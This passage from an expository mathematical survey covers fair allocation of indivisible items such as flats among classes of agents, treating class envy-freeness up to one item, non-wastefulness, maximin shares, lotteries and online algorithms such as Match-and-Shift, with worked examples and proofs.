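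A total of 2K + 12 is possible only if the third class gets both precious items and the first two classes divide the numbered items between them. Each of the first two classes could still get 6 from the third class's items after one item is removed, so CEF1 requires each to have at least 6. They have 12 between them, so each must have exactly 6. This is possible because one class can get 3 + 3 and the other 2 + 2 + 2. With the list 3, 3, 2, each class would need exactly 4, which is impossible.

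This theorem concerns the highest total value under CEF1. It does not imply that finding some non-wasteful CEF1 allocation is hard. With binary utilities, the planner can achieve CEF1 without losing any total value.

### Taking turns

A planner can guarantee non-wastefulness by accepting a weaker form of CEF1. In an α-CEF1 allocation, each class has at least α times the value it could get from any other class's items after one of those items is removed. Yokoyama and Igarashi adapt the round-robin algorithm from fair division for this purpose. The classes take turns in a fixed order, and each takes the remaining item with the highest marginal value for it. A class passes if it would gain from none of the remaining items.

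This gives every class at least half of what CEF1 requires. Let class p take items g_1, g_2 and so on, and let class q take h_1, h_2 and so on. Suppose first that p picks before q. When p took g_t, item h_t was still available, so g_t raised p's value by at least as much as h_t would have. Because returns diminish, h_t would add no more to p's final bundle than it would have added then. All of q's items together would therefore add no more to p's final bundle than p's own picks added in total:

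v_p(M_p ∪ M_q) − v_p(M_p) ≤ v_p(M_p).

So v_p(M_q) is at most 2v_p(M_p). If p passes at some point, the items that q takes afterwards would add nothing to p's value, so the inequality still holds. If q picks first, we disregard h_1 and compare g_1 with h_2, g_2 with h_3, and so on. The algorithm is therefore 1/2-CEF1.

Yokoyama and Igarashi prove that the result is also non-wasteful. No class would gain from a leftover item, since otherwise it would have taken it. Assignment valuations also ensure that an item a class took early does not become useless to it later. For such valuations, always taking the item with the highest marginal value gives the most valuable set of each size among the items already taken and those still available. If an earlier pick became useless when the class took its fifth item, the other four items would be worth as much as all five, and therefore more than the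 first four picks. This is impossible because the first four picks were the most valuable set of four.

Submodular valuations in general lack this property. Suppose a library values books by the number of different topics they cover. It first takes a book on four topics. Two later books each cover a different half of those topics, plus one new topic. Once the library has both, the first book adds nothing, and another library might want it.

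For classes, one half is the best factor that round-robin can guarantee. Suppose South picks first and its three households all like flats 1, 3 and 4. In North, one household likes flats 2 and 4, another likes only flat 1, and the third likes only flat 3. South takes flat 1, North takes flat 2, and then South takes flat 3. North cannot use flat 4 because its only household that likes flat 4 already has flat 2, so South takes flat 4 as well.

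North has housed one household. It could house all three in South's flats, and it could still house two if any one of those flats were removed. North would have done better to start with flat 3, but at that point flats 2 and 3 added the same amount to its value. This is a worst case. When utilities are random and there are many agents, the algorithm often avoids envy altogether.

### Maximizing the product of values

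The planner can also combine limited envy with full Pareto optimality by maximizing the product of the classes' values. Caragiannis and co-authors proved that, for additive valuations, this gives an allocation that is both Pareto optimal and envy-free up to one item. For classes, the product rule guarantees *marginal class envy-freeness up to one item*, which means that for any two classes p and q, some item j in q's bundle satisfies

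v_p(M_p) ≥ v_p(M_p ∪ M_q \ {j}) − v_p(M_p).

Under CEF1, a class compares its value with what it could get from the other class's items alone, while under the marginal version it compares its value with what those items would add to the items it already has. The 2019 paper obtains the marginal guarantee for classes by applying the theorem of Caragiannis and co-authors for submodular valuations.

The proof considers moving a single item. Suppose that every class has a positive value. For each item j that q holds, let x_j be its marginal value for p, and let y_j be what q would lose by giving it up. Moving j to p cannot raise the product, so

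(v_p(M_p) + x_j)(v_q(M_q) − y_j) ≤ v_p(M_p) · v_q(M_q),

which rearranges to

x_j / (v_p(M_p) + x_j) ≤ y_j / v_q(M_q).

By diminishing returns, the losses y_j add up to at most v_q(M_q), so the right-hand sides add up to at most 1, and so do the left-hand sides. Let g be the item with the largest x_j. Replacing every denominator on the left with v_p(M_p) + x_g can only make the fractions smaller, so the numbers x_j add up to at most v_p(M_p) + x_g. Without x_g, they add up to at most v_p(M_p). By diminishing returns again, adding the remaining items together to p's bundle would raise its value by at most v_p(M_p), which is the marginal condition.

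The marginal condition implies 1/2-CEF1, because p's value for q's items without j is at most v_p(M_p ∪ M_q \ {j}), which is at most 2v_p(M_p). The product rule thus matches round-robin's fairness guarantee and adds Pareto optimality, but it is much harder to carry out. Benabbou and colleagues prove that computing an allocation with the highest product is NP-hard even for two classes.

The product rule can also violate CEF1 even when another allocation satisfies it. Suppose North has one household, which values flat 1 at 2 and flats 2 and 3 at 3 each. South has two households, which both value flat 1 at 0 and flats 2 and 3 at 1 each. The product is highest, at 2 × 2 = 4, when North gets flat 1 and South gets flats 2 and 3. North then gets a value of 2 but would get 3 from either of South's flats, so it still envies South after disregarding one of them. Giving each district one of flats 2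 and 3 lowers the product to 3, but it removes all envy and is still Pareto optimal.

With two classes, the planner can guarantee more than one half. *Approximate Envy-Freeness and Pareto Optimality Beyond Additivity* (Chandramouleeswaran and Nimbhorkar, 2026) proves that two parties with submodular valuations always have a Pareto optimal allocation in which each gets at least two thirds of what envy-freeness up to one item requires.

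Another option is to keep CEF1 and relax efficiency. Mackenzie and Suzuki cite a theorem by Barman and Suzuki which implies that a CEF1 allocation always exists for which no other allocation more than doubles every class's value. This limits the overall loss but still allows waste, since an unused item may matter to only one class.

### Why CEF1 and Pareto optimality can conflict

Caragiannis and co-authors left open whether parties with submodular valuations always have an allocation that is both Pareto optimal and envy-free up to one item. In July 2026, Mackenzie and Suzuki showed that they do not always have one, using an example with two parties and eight items. Chandramouleeswaran and Nimbhorkar independently found an example with six items.

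We can describe the six-item example as two libraries dividing six books. Each library has its own list of seven topics and values a set of books at the number of those topics the set covers.

| Book | Topics covered for library 1 | Topics covered for library 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |
| b | 2, 6 | 2, 6 |
| c | 3, 7 | 3, 7 |
| d | 5, 6, 7 | 5, 6, 7 |
| e | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 3, 4 |
| f | 3, 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

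Only book a covers topic 1, and only book b covers topic 2. If one library gets both, the other can cover at most five topics. If they get one each, neither can cover more than six, and they cannot both cover six. If library 1 has book a, it also needs books c and e, e and f, or d and f to cover six topics. The remaining books then leave library 2 without topic 1 and without topic 3, 4 or 5, respectively. The same happens if library 1 has book b.

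So in every division, one library covers at most five topics and the other at most seven. Exactly two divisions reach these limits:

- Library 1 gets a, b, c and f and covers seven topics, while library 2 gets d and e and covers five.
- Library 1 gets d and f and covers five topics, while library 2 gets a, b, c and e and covers seven.

These two divisions are the only Pareto optimal ones, because every other division leaves one library worse off than in one of these two and the other library no better off. In the first, library 2 covers five topics but could cover six with library 1's books, whichever one of those books is removed. The same is true in the second with the roles reversed, so neither division is envy-free up to one item.

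Some division of these books is still both fair and non-wasteful. Suppose library 1 gets a, c and e, and library 2 gets b, d and f. Each library covers as many topics with its own books as it could with the other's (six for library 1, five for library 2), so neither envies the other. The only book either library could spare is d, which would add nothing for library 1, so the division is non-wasteful. It is not Pareto optimal, because the first of the two divisions above gives library 1 a seventh topic without any loss to library 2. Reaching that division means moving three books at once.

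The example also does not apply directly to classes, because no class could have these valuations. Books a and b together are worth 4 to either library, and book d alone is worth 3, for a total of 7. If a class had these values, it would get the most from a and b by giving them to two different members. The member who gets the most from d could be the same as at most one of those two. The class could therefore combine d with whichever of a and b went to somebody else, and the values of that pair and of the remaining book would still add up to at least 7. For the libraries, both such totals are only 6, because a and d are worth 4 and b is worth 2, while b and d are worth 4 and a is worth 2.

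A more general version of this condition, in which the class already holds other items, also rules out the valuations in the eight-item example. In that example, an allocation is envy-free up to one item only if it gives each party four items, and for every such allocation, both parties prefer some division into three and five.

In *Fair Division with Strictly Increasing Valuations*, Teh (2026) modifies the eight-item example so that every marginal value is positive. No allocation of these items is both envy-free up to one item and Pareto optimal. For example, one allocation that is envy-free up to one item gives the parties values of 46 and 50, but a division into three and five items gives them 47 and 53. Every allocation that hands out all eight items is still non-wasteful, including the fair ones, because every marginal value is positive.

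### When everyone who can use an item values it equally

Pareto optimality and CEF1 are compatible if all classes have the same valuation. To see why, choose an allocation by the leximin rule. Suppose p envies q by more than one item. As with binary utilities, diminishing returns imply that q holds some item j that would raise p's value. If q gives j to p, then p is better off than before. Class q keeps the items in M_q \ {j}, and

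v_q(M_q \ {j}) = v_p(M_q \ {j}) > v_p(M_p).

Both classes now have more value than p had before, and the other classes are unaffected. The new allocation is therefore better by the leximin rule, which contradicts our choice of the original. However, the argument can fail when valuations differ even slightly, as with the two libraries, whose valuations differ only in that books e and f swap roles.

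The argument still works if the first equality is only an inequality, so that q values the items it keeps at least as highly as p does. Mackenzie and Suzuki use this to prove a more general result, in which each item has the same fixed value to every agent who can use it, but different agents can use different items. For example, a flat might be worth its market rent to any household that can live there and nothing to the others. If q holds only items that it uses, its value for them is the sum of their fixed values, and no other class can get more from the same items.

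The proof therefore starts with a leximin allocation, chosen from those in which every class uses every item it holds. The planner then hands out the leftover items as described earlier for binary utilities, and the result is CEF1 and Pareto optimal for any number of classes. Binary utilities are the special case in which every item has the fixed value 1.

Even in this setting, choosing an allocation by a weighted sum of the classes' values can fail. In an example from Mackenzie and Suzuki, items have fixed values: a and b are worth 1 each, and c and d are worth 3 each. In one class, one member can use a or c and another can use b or d. In the other class, one member can use a or d and another can use b or c.

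With equal weights, the sum is highest when one class gets c and d, worth 6, and the other gets a and b, worth 2. The second class could get 3 from either c or d alone, so it envies the first by more than one item. Changing the weights only affects which class gets c and d. The CEF1 allocations give one class 4 and the other 3. They are Pareto optimal, but no positive weights select them. Many methods for additive valuations work by finding suitable weights, so they cannot provide a general proof for classes.

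### The unanswered question

The 2019 paper asks whether an allocation that is both CEF1 and non-wasteful always exists, for any finite set of items, any division of a finite set of agents into classes and any nonnegative utilities. No published proof or counterexample was known as of November 2026.

Benabbou and colleagues propose an algorithm that might find such an allocation. It starts with an allocation that has the highest possible total value, then moves items to classes that envy others by more than one item, each time choosing the move that is best for total value. A class that loses an item may take a withheld one that it can use. If a new item leaves one of a class's old items without a user, that old item passes to the class that would gain most from it.

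If the algorithm stops, the result is CEF1 and non-wasteful by the paper's measure. But the paper does not prove that it always stops, and the earlier argument from squared bundle sizes does not carry over to general utilities. The paper's experiments with film ratings suggest that the method often limits envy with little loss of efficiency.

Every Pareto optimal allocation is non-wasteful, so results on Pareto optimality settle some further cases. Chandramouleeswaran and Nimbhorkar prove that a Pareto optimal allocation that is envy-free up to one item exists when one party has any submodular valuation and all the others share the same additive one. This covers a small district alongside several large ones if each large district has enough households to use every flat and all households in the large districts have the same tastes. They also prove that such an allocation exists for two parties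 with submodular valuations and at most five items.

Mackenzie and Suzuki conjecture that CEF1 and Pareto optimality remain compatible when each party has its own fixed values for the items. A proof would cover classes in which all members who can use an item value it equally, even if other classes value it differently. It would not cover a district where one household values a flat at 6 and another values it at 5.

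A counterexample with two classes would need at least six items. A counterexample with any number of classes would need a class with fewer members than there are items or an agent who values some item at zero, because otherwise the envy-cycle algorithm gives a non-wasteful CEF1 allocation.

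## Guaranteed shares and lotteries

Class envy-freeness and CEF1 both compare a class with the other classes. A planner can instead guarantee each class a minimum value that depends only on its own preferences, the available items and the number of classes.

Suppose North must divide the city's flats into one bundle per district, and every other district picks a bundle before North does. North may end up with the bundle it values least, so it should make that bundle as valuable as it can. The value it can secure in this way is its *class maximin share*. For class p among k classes,

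mms_p = the maximum, over all divisions of the items into k bundles, of the lowest value v_p(S) of any bundle S.

*Class proportionality* sets the share in the same way but lets the class cut items into fractions. A member may hold parts of several items, as long as the parts add up to at most one item. The best division puts 1/k of every item in each bundle. Such a bundle is worth at least as much as the worst bundle in any other division, because averaging the best uses of that division's k bundles gives a possible use of the even bundle. The *proportional share* of a class is therefore its value for 1/k of every item.

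Hosseini and colleagues adapted both shares to classes. Their formulas range over matchings, which would limit each bundle to at most one item per member of the corresponding class, but in their proofs the class can divide the items freely, as above.

This example again uses the two districts and three flats. In North, A values the flats at 6, 4 and 3, and B at 5, 2 and 0. In South, C values them at 3, 5 and 2, and D at 4, 4 and 3.

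| Division into two bundles | Values to North | Values to South |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 2 and 3 | 6 and 5 | 4 and 8 |
| 2 / 1 and 3 | 4 and 8 | 5 and 6 |
| 3 / 1 and 2 | 3 and 9 | 3 and 9 |

North does best with the first division and South with the second, so each has a maximin share of 5. North's proportional share is its value for half of each flat. B takes the half of flat 1 and A takes the other two halves, for a total of 2.5 + 2 + 1.5 = 6. South's proportional share is also 6.

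Giving flat 1 to North and the others to South yields values of 6 for North and 8 for South, which meets both standards. Giving flats 1 and 3 to North and flat 2 to South yields 8 and 5. Both districts then get their maximin shares, but South gets less than its proportional share.

A simpler rule would guarantee each class 1/k of its value for all the items. Hosseini and colleagues reject this because it no longer guarantees the maximin share when valuations are not additive. North values the whole stock at 9, and half of that is 4.5, which is less than its maximin share of 5.

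No rule that allocates whole items can guarantee the proportional share. If two households want the only flat, each household's proportional share is half the value it places on the flat, but one of them gets nothing. The maximin share is 0 for both, because dividing one flat into two bundles leaves one bundle empty.

### Why guaranteed shares do not force waste

Suppose some allocation gives every class its share, by either definition. Among all such allocations, choose one with the highest total value. If it wasted an item, the planner could move that item to a class that would gain from it. No class would lose, so every class would still have its share, but the total would be higher. This contradicts the choice of allocation, so no item is wasted. The same argument shows that the allocation is Pareto optimal.

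The argument works because a share is a minimum for a class's own value, and another class's gain cannot raise that minimum. Such a gain can create envy, however. If a city has three identical flats and two districts of two households each, each district's maximin share is 1. When each district has one flat, the city can give the third to either and both still have their shares, but the district with one flat will then envy the other.

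Hosseini and colleagues prove a version for binary utilities when items arrive one at a time and the planner cannot reassign them (Proposition 2). The planner simulates any rule that guarantees some fraction of the share. If the rule gives an item to an agent who has none in the real matching, the planner does the same. Otherwise the planner gives it to any agent who likes it and has none. Every agent who gets an item in the simulation also has one in the real matching, so no class does worse than in the simulation. The real matching is also agent-level non-wasteful.

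These results assume that the shares are attainable. *Existence and Computation of Maximin Fair Allocations Under Matroid-Rank Valuations* (Barman and Verma, 2020) proves that they always are when utilities are binary. The procedure starts with an allocation of maximum total value and exchanges items along chains of bundles until every class has its maximin share. It keeps the total at its maximum and runs in polynomial time.

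With general utilities, some instances have no allocation that gives everyone their maximin share. This is true even for additive valuations, which large classes can reproduce. For submodular valuations, Barman and Verma cite a theorem that guarantees each party at least a third of its maximin share. By the argument above, the planner can combine this smaller guarantee with non-wastefulness.

### A guaranteed share can leave strong envy

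A district's maximin share is often low. If there are k districts and everyone likes all m flats, the share is m/k rounded down, or the number of households in the district if that is smaller. If there are fewer flats than districts, every district's share is zero.

Hosseini and colleagues use this to show that maximin shares do not guarantee any fraction of CEF1. Suppose there are three districts of three households and two flats that every household likes. Giving both flats to one district satisfies every maximin share and wastes nothing. The other two districts get nothing, though each could house one household in the first district's flats even after disregarding one flat. The example needs at least three classes, because with two classes the same construction has only one item, which a class may disregard under CEF1.

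Conversely, a matching can be envy-free and still give a class only a small part of its maximin share. Suppose there are three estates of four flats each. The classes North, South and East have four households each. North's households like only the first estate, South's only the second, and East's only the third. A fourth class, West, has three households, each liking a different estate.

West could divide the twelve flats into four bundles with one flat from each estate, so its maximin share is 3. Suppose the city gives West one flat in the first estate, North the other three flats there, and South and East all the flats they like. West then houses one household, and it could house only one in any other district's flats, because each of those districts holds flats from a single estate. No district envies another and every flat is in use, but West gets only a third of its maximin share. With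 k classes, the same construction gives the last class 1/(k − 1) of its share, so envy-freeness and non-wastefulness together don't guarantee any fixed fraction of the maximin share for all k.

This example corrects one in the appendix of Hosseini and colleagues, which gives the last class nothing and describes the matching as CEF1. The matching is not CEF1, because West could still house one household in South's four flats if one flat were removed. With binary utilities, a CEF1 and non-wasteful matching never leaves a class with nothing if its maximin share is positive. When there are k classes, such a class likes at least k items. If it received nothing, non-wastefulness would require the other k − 1 classes to hold all of those items, so one of them would hold at least two. The class would still envy that one after one item was disregarded.

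Barman and Verma note that envy-freeness up to one item guarantees the maximin share if a party's valuation counts the items it likes and the planner hands out every item. The implication fails for West because each of its households can use only one flat. West would need flats from several estates to reach its share, but envy-freeness compares it with only one other district at a time.

### Combining CEF1 with part of the maximin share

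Hosseini and colleagues left open whether CEF1 and non-wastefulness are compatible with any positive fraction of the maximin share when all items are known in advance. For binary utilities, the setting of their question, Babaioff, Ezra and Feige had already proved in *Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Dichotomous Valuations* (2020) that the leximin rule gives each class at least half its maximin share. This answers the question, because a leximin allocation without idle items is also CEF1 and has the highest possible total value, so it wastes nothing.

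A counting argument gives the bound of one half. Let class p have value t in such an allocation, and suppose its maximin share s were at least 2t + 1. Then there are k separate bundles, each with s items that p could all use at once. In each bundle, at most t items would add nothing to p's current value. If p received all of these items, its value would still be t, by diminishing returns. But on their own they are worth their full number to p, so there cannot be more than t of them.

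Each bundle therefore contains at least s − t ≥ t + 1 items that would raise p's value, so there are at least k(t + 1) such items in total. The other k − 1 classes hold all of them, since otherwise the total value could rise, so some class q holds at least t + 2 of them. Moving one of these to p would keep the total value the same and make the values more equal, which contradicts the leximin rule. Therefore s is at most 2t.

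The leximin rule does not always provide the full maximin share. Suppose there are six flats in three pairs. Each of South's three households likes a different pair, so South's maximin share is 3. North's two households both like only the first pair. The leximin rule gives North the first pair, so only two of South's households get flats they like. If North got only one of those flats, South could house all three of its households. Four households would still get flats they like, both districts would have their maximin shares, and neither would envy the other.

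Barman and Verma's theorem guarantees the full share but does not ensure CEF1. The leximin rule achieves CEF1 but guarantees only half the share. Neither result settles whether a planner can always combine CEF1 and non-wastefulness with the full share. With general utilities, it is not even known whether CEF1 and non-wastefulness are always compatible.

### Fairness before and after a draw

A planner can also choose the matching by lottery. A lottery is *class envy-free in expectation* if, for any two classes p and q,

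E[u_p(M)] ≥ E[v_p(M_q)],

where E denotes the average over the possible matchings M, weighted by their probabilities. This is fairness before the draw, or *ex ante*. A property holds after the draw, or *ex post*, if every matching the lottery can produce has it.

The coin toss for a single flat is fair before the draw but not after it, when one household has nothing. Before the draw, a household that values the flat at 6 places an expected value of 3 on both its own outcome and the other household's.

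Fairness before the draw does not limit how unequal the outcome can be. In the earlier example, ten flats are worth 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 to every household in two districts. The city could toss a coin to decide which district gets the best flat and which gets the other nine, or to decide which district gets all ten. Either way, each district's expected value is 511.5, so neither envies the other before the draw. Afterwards, the losing district envies the other by 1 under the first lottery and by 1,023 under the second, which leaves it with nothing.

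For any utilities, a lottery can give each class its proportional share in expectation, without envy before the draw. Each of the k classes is first assigned 1/k of every item, and these fractions are matched optimally to its members. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, the resulting fractional matching is a weighted average of ordinary matchings, and the lottery picks each of these with probability equal to its weight. Each class's expected value is then exactly its proportional share. A class would expect no more from another class's items, because a random bundle is worth on average at most as much as the corresponding fractions of the items, and the other class's fractions are at most 1/k of each item.

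In the three-flat example, this amounts to tossing a coin to decide which district gets flats 1 and 2 and which gets flat 3. Each district expects (9 + 3)/2 = 6. But the loser gets only 3, which is less than its maximin share, and still envies the winner after disregarding one flat. The lottery is also inefficient, since giving flat 1 to North and the others to South guarantees them 6 and 8.

### Lotteries that are also efficient

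Cole and Tao (2019) prove in *On the Existence of Pareto Efficient and Envy-Free Allocations* that some lottery is both envy-free and Pareto optimal in expectation, for any utilities and any number of players. They assume only that any two players may exchange bundles. Classes meet this condition if they may hold items they do not use.

The lottery can produce only Pareto optimal allocations, because replacing any other allocation with a Pareto improvement would raise some class's expected value without lowering any other's. Every outcome is therefore non-wasteful. A city that requires fairness only before the draw can always have both fairness and non-wastefulness.

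The proof gives each player a positive weight and considers lotteries that maximize the weighted sum of expected utilities, which makes them Pareto optimal. It then adjusts the weights by comparing each player's expected utility with what they would expect from the bundle they like most. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some lottery and set of weights unchanged.

As with ordinary allocations, Pareto optimality rules out cycles of envy, so at least one player envies nobody. If another player were envious, the adjustment would lower the weight of a player who envies nobody, so the weights would not be at a fixed point. The proof also sets a minimum weight, low enough that some player who envies nobody has a weight above it.

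The existence proof does not provide a practical method. Cole and Tao show that two players with submodular utilities may have to exchange an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of items. Districts avoid this obstacle because each can describe its valuation with a table of its households' utilities. *On the complexity of Pareto-optimal and envy-free lotteries* (Caragiannis, 2023) gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time when the number of agents is constant and the input lists each agent's utility for the bundles in every admissible partition. Finding the Pareto-optimal and envy-free lottery with the highest total utility is NP-hard.

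With binary utilities, a planner can run a lottery that is fair before the draw and limits envy after it. Babaioff and colleagues draw a random priority order and use it to choose among the leximin allocations without idle items. Every outcome has the highest total value, satisfies CEF1 and gives each class at least half its maximin share. For example, if two districts with two households each compete for three identical flats, the district that comes first in the order gets two flats and the other gets one, so each district expects 1.5 flats before the draw.

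The lottery satisfies a stronger condition than envy-freeness in expectation. For every number t, a class is at least as likely to get a value of t or more from its own items as it would be from another class's items. The difference matters to a district that cares about risk. If one district is sure to get one flat and another gets two or none on a coin toss, both expect one flat. But if the first district badly needs two, it may prefer the coin toss.

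For general additive valuations, Babaioff and colleagues cite work by Freeman and co-authors that combines envy-freeness before the draw with envy-freeness up to one item after it. Also requiring economic efficiency can make this combination impossible.

### Items that can be divided

If items are divisible and all available at once, the planner can give each of the k classes 1/k of every item. This is class envy-free and gives each class its proportional share, but it can waste items when classes have limited capacity. Suppose a class of one agent and a class of three share four identical items that everyone likes. Each class gets two items, but the smaller class can use only one. Passing the surplus to the larger class leaves both with at least their proportional shares. Proportionality and non-wastefulness are therefore always compatible, as they are with whole items.

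With binary utilities, exact class envy-freeness is compatible with non-wastefulness too. Among the divisions with the highest total value and nothing idle, the one with the smallest sum of squared class values satisfies both. If class p envied class q in this division, q would have a higher value than p and would hold some item that p could use. Moving a small enough amount of that item to p would keep the total the same and lower the sum of squares, so the sum could not have been the smallest. When items must stay whole, envy of up to one item can remain because the planner cannot move less than one.

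The theorems that Cole and Tao survey on envy-free and Pareto optimal divisions under general utilities depend, like Varian's, on assumptions about valuations. Some assume that more of an item is always better, which is false for a class whose members all have as much as they can use of the items they like best. Cole and Tao also cite an example with two divisible items and three players in which no division is both envy-free and Pareto optimal, and they leave open whether lotteries over divisions could always achieve both properties.

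## Items that must be matched as they arrive

The results so far assume that the planner knows all the items before matching any of them, but many planners don't. For example, flats fall vacant throughout the year, and a food bank has to pass on perishable donations soon after they come in. Hosseini and colleagues therefore study an *online* model, in which items arrive one at a time. When an item arrives, the planner learns which agents like it and must immediately match it to one of them or discard it, without being able to change the decision later.

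The planner knows the agents and their classes from the start, but not which items will come, in what order or how many. A guarantee has to hold for every possible sequence of items, and since the sequence may stop at any point, it has to hold after every item. Utilities are binary, and waste is judged at the agent level, so if any unsaturated agents like the arriving item, the planner must match it to one of them.

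The earlier algorithm that reconciles CEF1 with non-wastefulness for binary utilities does not work here, because it takes back items it has already assigned.

### Four flats and six households

Hosseini and colleagues show with a small example that the online planner cannot always achieve both conditions. North has households a1, a2 and a3, and South has b1, b2 and b3. Four flats arrive one at a time.

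| Flat | Households that like it | Recipient | North's total | South's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | a1 and b1 | a1 | 1 | 0 |
| o2 | a2 and b2 | b2 | 1 | 1 |
| o3 | a3 and b3 | b3 | 1 | 2 |
| o4 | a1 and b1 | b1 | 1 | 3 |

The districts are still in the same position, so we can assume that a1 gets flat o1. Flat o2 must then go to South. If North got both flats, South would have none and could still use one of North's flats after disregarding the other, so the matching would not be α-CEF1 for any positive α.

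Flat o3 can go to either district. Suppose it goes to b3. The next flat, o4, suits only a1, who already has a flat, and b1, who does not. Non-wastefulness requires the planner to give it to b1. North has now housed one household but could house all three in South's flats, with a2 in o2, a3 in o3 and a1 in o4. North could still house two households after disregarding any one of these flats, so it has half of what CEF1 requires.

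Giving o3 to a3 does not avoid the problem, because the fourth flat may instead suit only a2 and b2. Household b2 already has a flat, so a2 gets the new one, leaving North with three flats and South with one. Whatever a deterministic planner does, one of these sequences leads to a 3–1 division, so no deterministic non-wasteful algorithm can guarantee α-CEF1 for any α above 1/2.

If the planner had known all the flats in the table beforehand, it could have given o4 to a1, o2 to a2, o1 to b1 and o3 to b3. Each district would then house two households and could house exactly two in the other's flats. This matching is fully envy-free and non-wasteful, and it uses all four flats, as the 3–1 division does. The conflict in this example therefore arises only because the planner did not know which flats would arrive.

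When o3 arrives, the only fact the planner lacks is which applicants the next flat will suit. North should get o3 if the next flat will suit a1 and b1, and South should get it if the next flat will suit a2 and b2. In both cases the districts end with two flats each and no envy.

### Relaxations that leave the limit in place

Hosseini and colleagues point out that the outcome in the example would be the same even if the planner decided only which district gets each flat and households within a district could exchange flats at the end. North has a single flat, which a1 already uses, and all three of South's households have flats they like. To reduce the envy, the planner would have to move a flat from one district to the other, for example by giving o2 to a2.

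A pessimistic comparison, which assumes North would make the worst use of South's flats, does not help either. Each of these flats suits exactly one household in North, and no two suit the same household, so the worst use is the same as the best. North could still house two households with any one of the flats removed.

The same example limits how much of the maximin share an algorithm can guarantee. North could split the flats into two pairs, o1 and o2, and o3 and o4, and house two households with either pair, so its maximin share is 2, but it gets only 1. As shown earlier, discarding items does not help a planner guarantee shares, so no deterministic online algorithm, wasteful or not, can guarantee more than half the maximin share.

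### Match-and-Shift

A planner can always guarantee one half by using Match-and-Shift, an algorithm by Hosseini and colleagues that keeps the classes in a queue. Each arriving item goes to the first class with an unsaturated member who likes it, and any such member may receive it. That class then moves to the back of the queue. If no unsaturated agent likes the item, the planner discards it.

Under Match-and-Shift, a class that cannot use an arriving item keeps its place in the queue. If classes instead took turns in a fixed order, a class could repeatedly lose its turn because none of its unsaturated members liked the item that arrived.

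The proof of the 1/2-CEF1 guarantee compares a class p, which ends up with t items, with another class q. All of p's items go to members who like them, so p's value is t. An item that q receives is *contested* if it appeals to some member of p who never receives anything. When a contested item arrives, p could use it, so q must be ahead of p in the queue. After receiving the item, q moves behind p and can get ahead again only once p has received an item. Class q therefore gets at most one contested item before p's first item and at most one after each of p's t items, for a total of at most t + 1.

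If q holds no contested items, only the t saturated members of p could use anything q has. Class p then gets at most t from q's items and feels no envy. Otherwise, let p disregard one contested item j, which leaves at most t others. However p matches q's remaining items to its own members, each pair contains either a contested item or one of p's t saturated members. Hence

v_p(M_q \ {j}) ≤ t + t = 2t,

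and p has at least half of what CEF1 requires.

In the four-flat example, Match-and-Shift gives o1 to North, o2 to South and o3 to North. If the fourth flat suits a1 and b1, the division is 2–2. If it suits a2 and b2, North gets it and the division is 3–1, which attains the bound of one half.

A similar count shows that each class gets at least half its maximin share. Because the algorithm is non-wasteful, it also produces a matching at least half as large as the largest possible. No deterministic online algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction either. If two agents like the first item, the second item may appeal only to the agent who got the first, so the planner matches one item when two could have been matched.

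### Beyond binary matching

Wang and Wei (2025), in *Online Fair Allocations with Binary Valuations and Beyond*, extend the queue to all matroid rank valuations, where each item adds 0 or 1 to a party's value, with diminishing returns. An arriving item goes to the first party in the queue whose value it would raise. When the parties are classes, the planner fixes only which class gets each item, and the class may reassign its items among its members. The queue still guarantees 1/2 for both envy-freeness up to one item and the maximin share, and they prove that neither guarantee can be improved.

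Allowing reassignment reduces waste. In the earlier example, a1 and a2 are in the same class, a1 holds o1 and also likes o2, and a2 likes only o1. If o2 arrives last, Match-and-Shift discards it, but Wang and Wei's algorithm gives it to the class, which can then move a1 to o2 and give o1 to a2. The algorithm's outcomes pass the stricter class-level test because every item a class holds adds 1 to its value and no class would gain from a discarded item.

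With general utilities, even one half is out of reach. Wang and Wei prove this for two parties with additive valuations and three possible values for an item. Two classes with three identical members each can reproduce their example:

| | First item | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Class 2 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |

Suppose class 1 gets the first item. (If class 2 gets it, the two classes' values for the second item are swapped.) The second item must go to class 2, because otherwise class 2 would have nothing while class 1 held two items that class 2 values. If the third item goes to class 1, class 2 has a value of 0.01 and could get 1 from class 1's items after disregarding the best one. If it goes to class 2, class 1 has a value of 1 and could get 100 from either of class 2's items. Either way, one class has only a hundredth of what CEF1 requires. Replacing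 100 and 0.01 with more extreme numbers makes this fraction arbitrarily small, so no deterministic non-wasteful algorithm can guarantee any positive fraction.

Wang and Wei show that an algorithm can again guarantee one half of CEF1, the best possible fraction, for two parties with additive valuations if each party has only two possible values for an item, both positive. They also show that in this setting no non-wasteful algorithm can guarantee both a positive fraction of CEF1 and a positive fraction of the highest total value.

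Another way to relax the model is to let the planner take back a few items. Wang and Wei cite work by He and co-authors on the fewest such changes needed to maintain envy-freeness up to one item.

### Choosing the class at random

A planner who assigns o3 by a coin toss cannot be forced into the bad case every time. Hosseini and colleagues found a randomized algorithm for indivisible items, based on a random ranking of the agents, that achieves a 1 − 1/e fraction (about 0.632) of class envy-freeness in expectation, but it can waste items. They asked whether a randomized algorithm could be non-wasteful and still achieve any reasonable fraction.

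Hajiaghayi and colleagues answered the question with a simple rule. When an item arrives, the planner lists the classes that have an unsaturated member who likes it and picks one of them with equal probability. The planner then gives the item to a random unsaturated member of that class who likes it. Every outcome is agent-level non-wasteful, and before the draw each class expects at least half of what it would expect from any other class's items.

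The factor of one half follows from a counting argument like the one for Match-and-Shift. Let L be the number of items q receives that some unsaturated member of p liked when they arrived. Whenever such an item arrives, p is in the draw, so p is at least as likely as q to get it. L is therefore at most p's value on average.

Now match q's items to p's members in the best possible way. Each pair contains either one of the L items or a member of p who already had something when the item arrived. There are at most u_p(M) such members, so

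v_p(M_q) ≤ u_p(M) + L.

Taking averages gives E[v_p(M_q)] ≤ 2E[u_p(M)].

For the four-flat table, the random rule does better than this. Whichever district gets o1, the other gets o4, and each of the other two flats is equally likely to go to either district. Both districts expect two flats, and neither envies the other before the draw. But half the time, o2 and o3 go to the same district, so the division is 3–1.

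The random rule's outcomes can be much more uneven. If two large districts compete for ten flats that everyone likes, the chance that one district gets them all is 1 in 512. Match-and-Shift would always give each district five. A city that has to defend the actual outcome may therefore prefer Match-and-Shift, even though the random rule meets a condition that does not allow a class to disregard an item.

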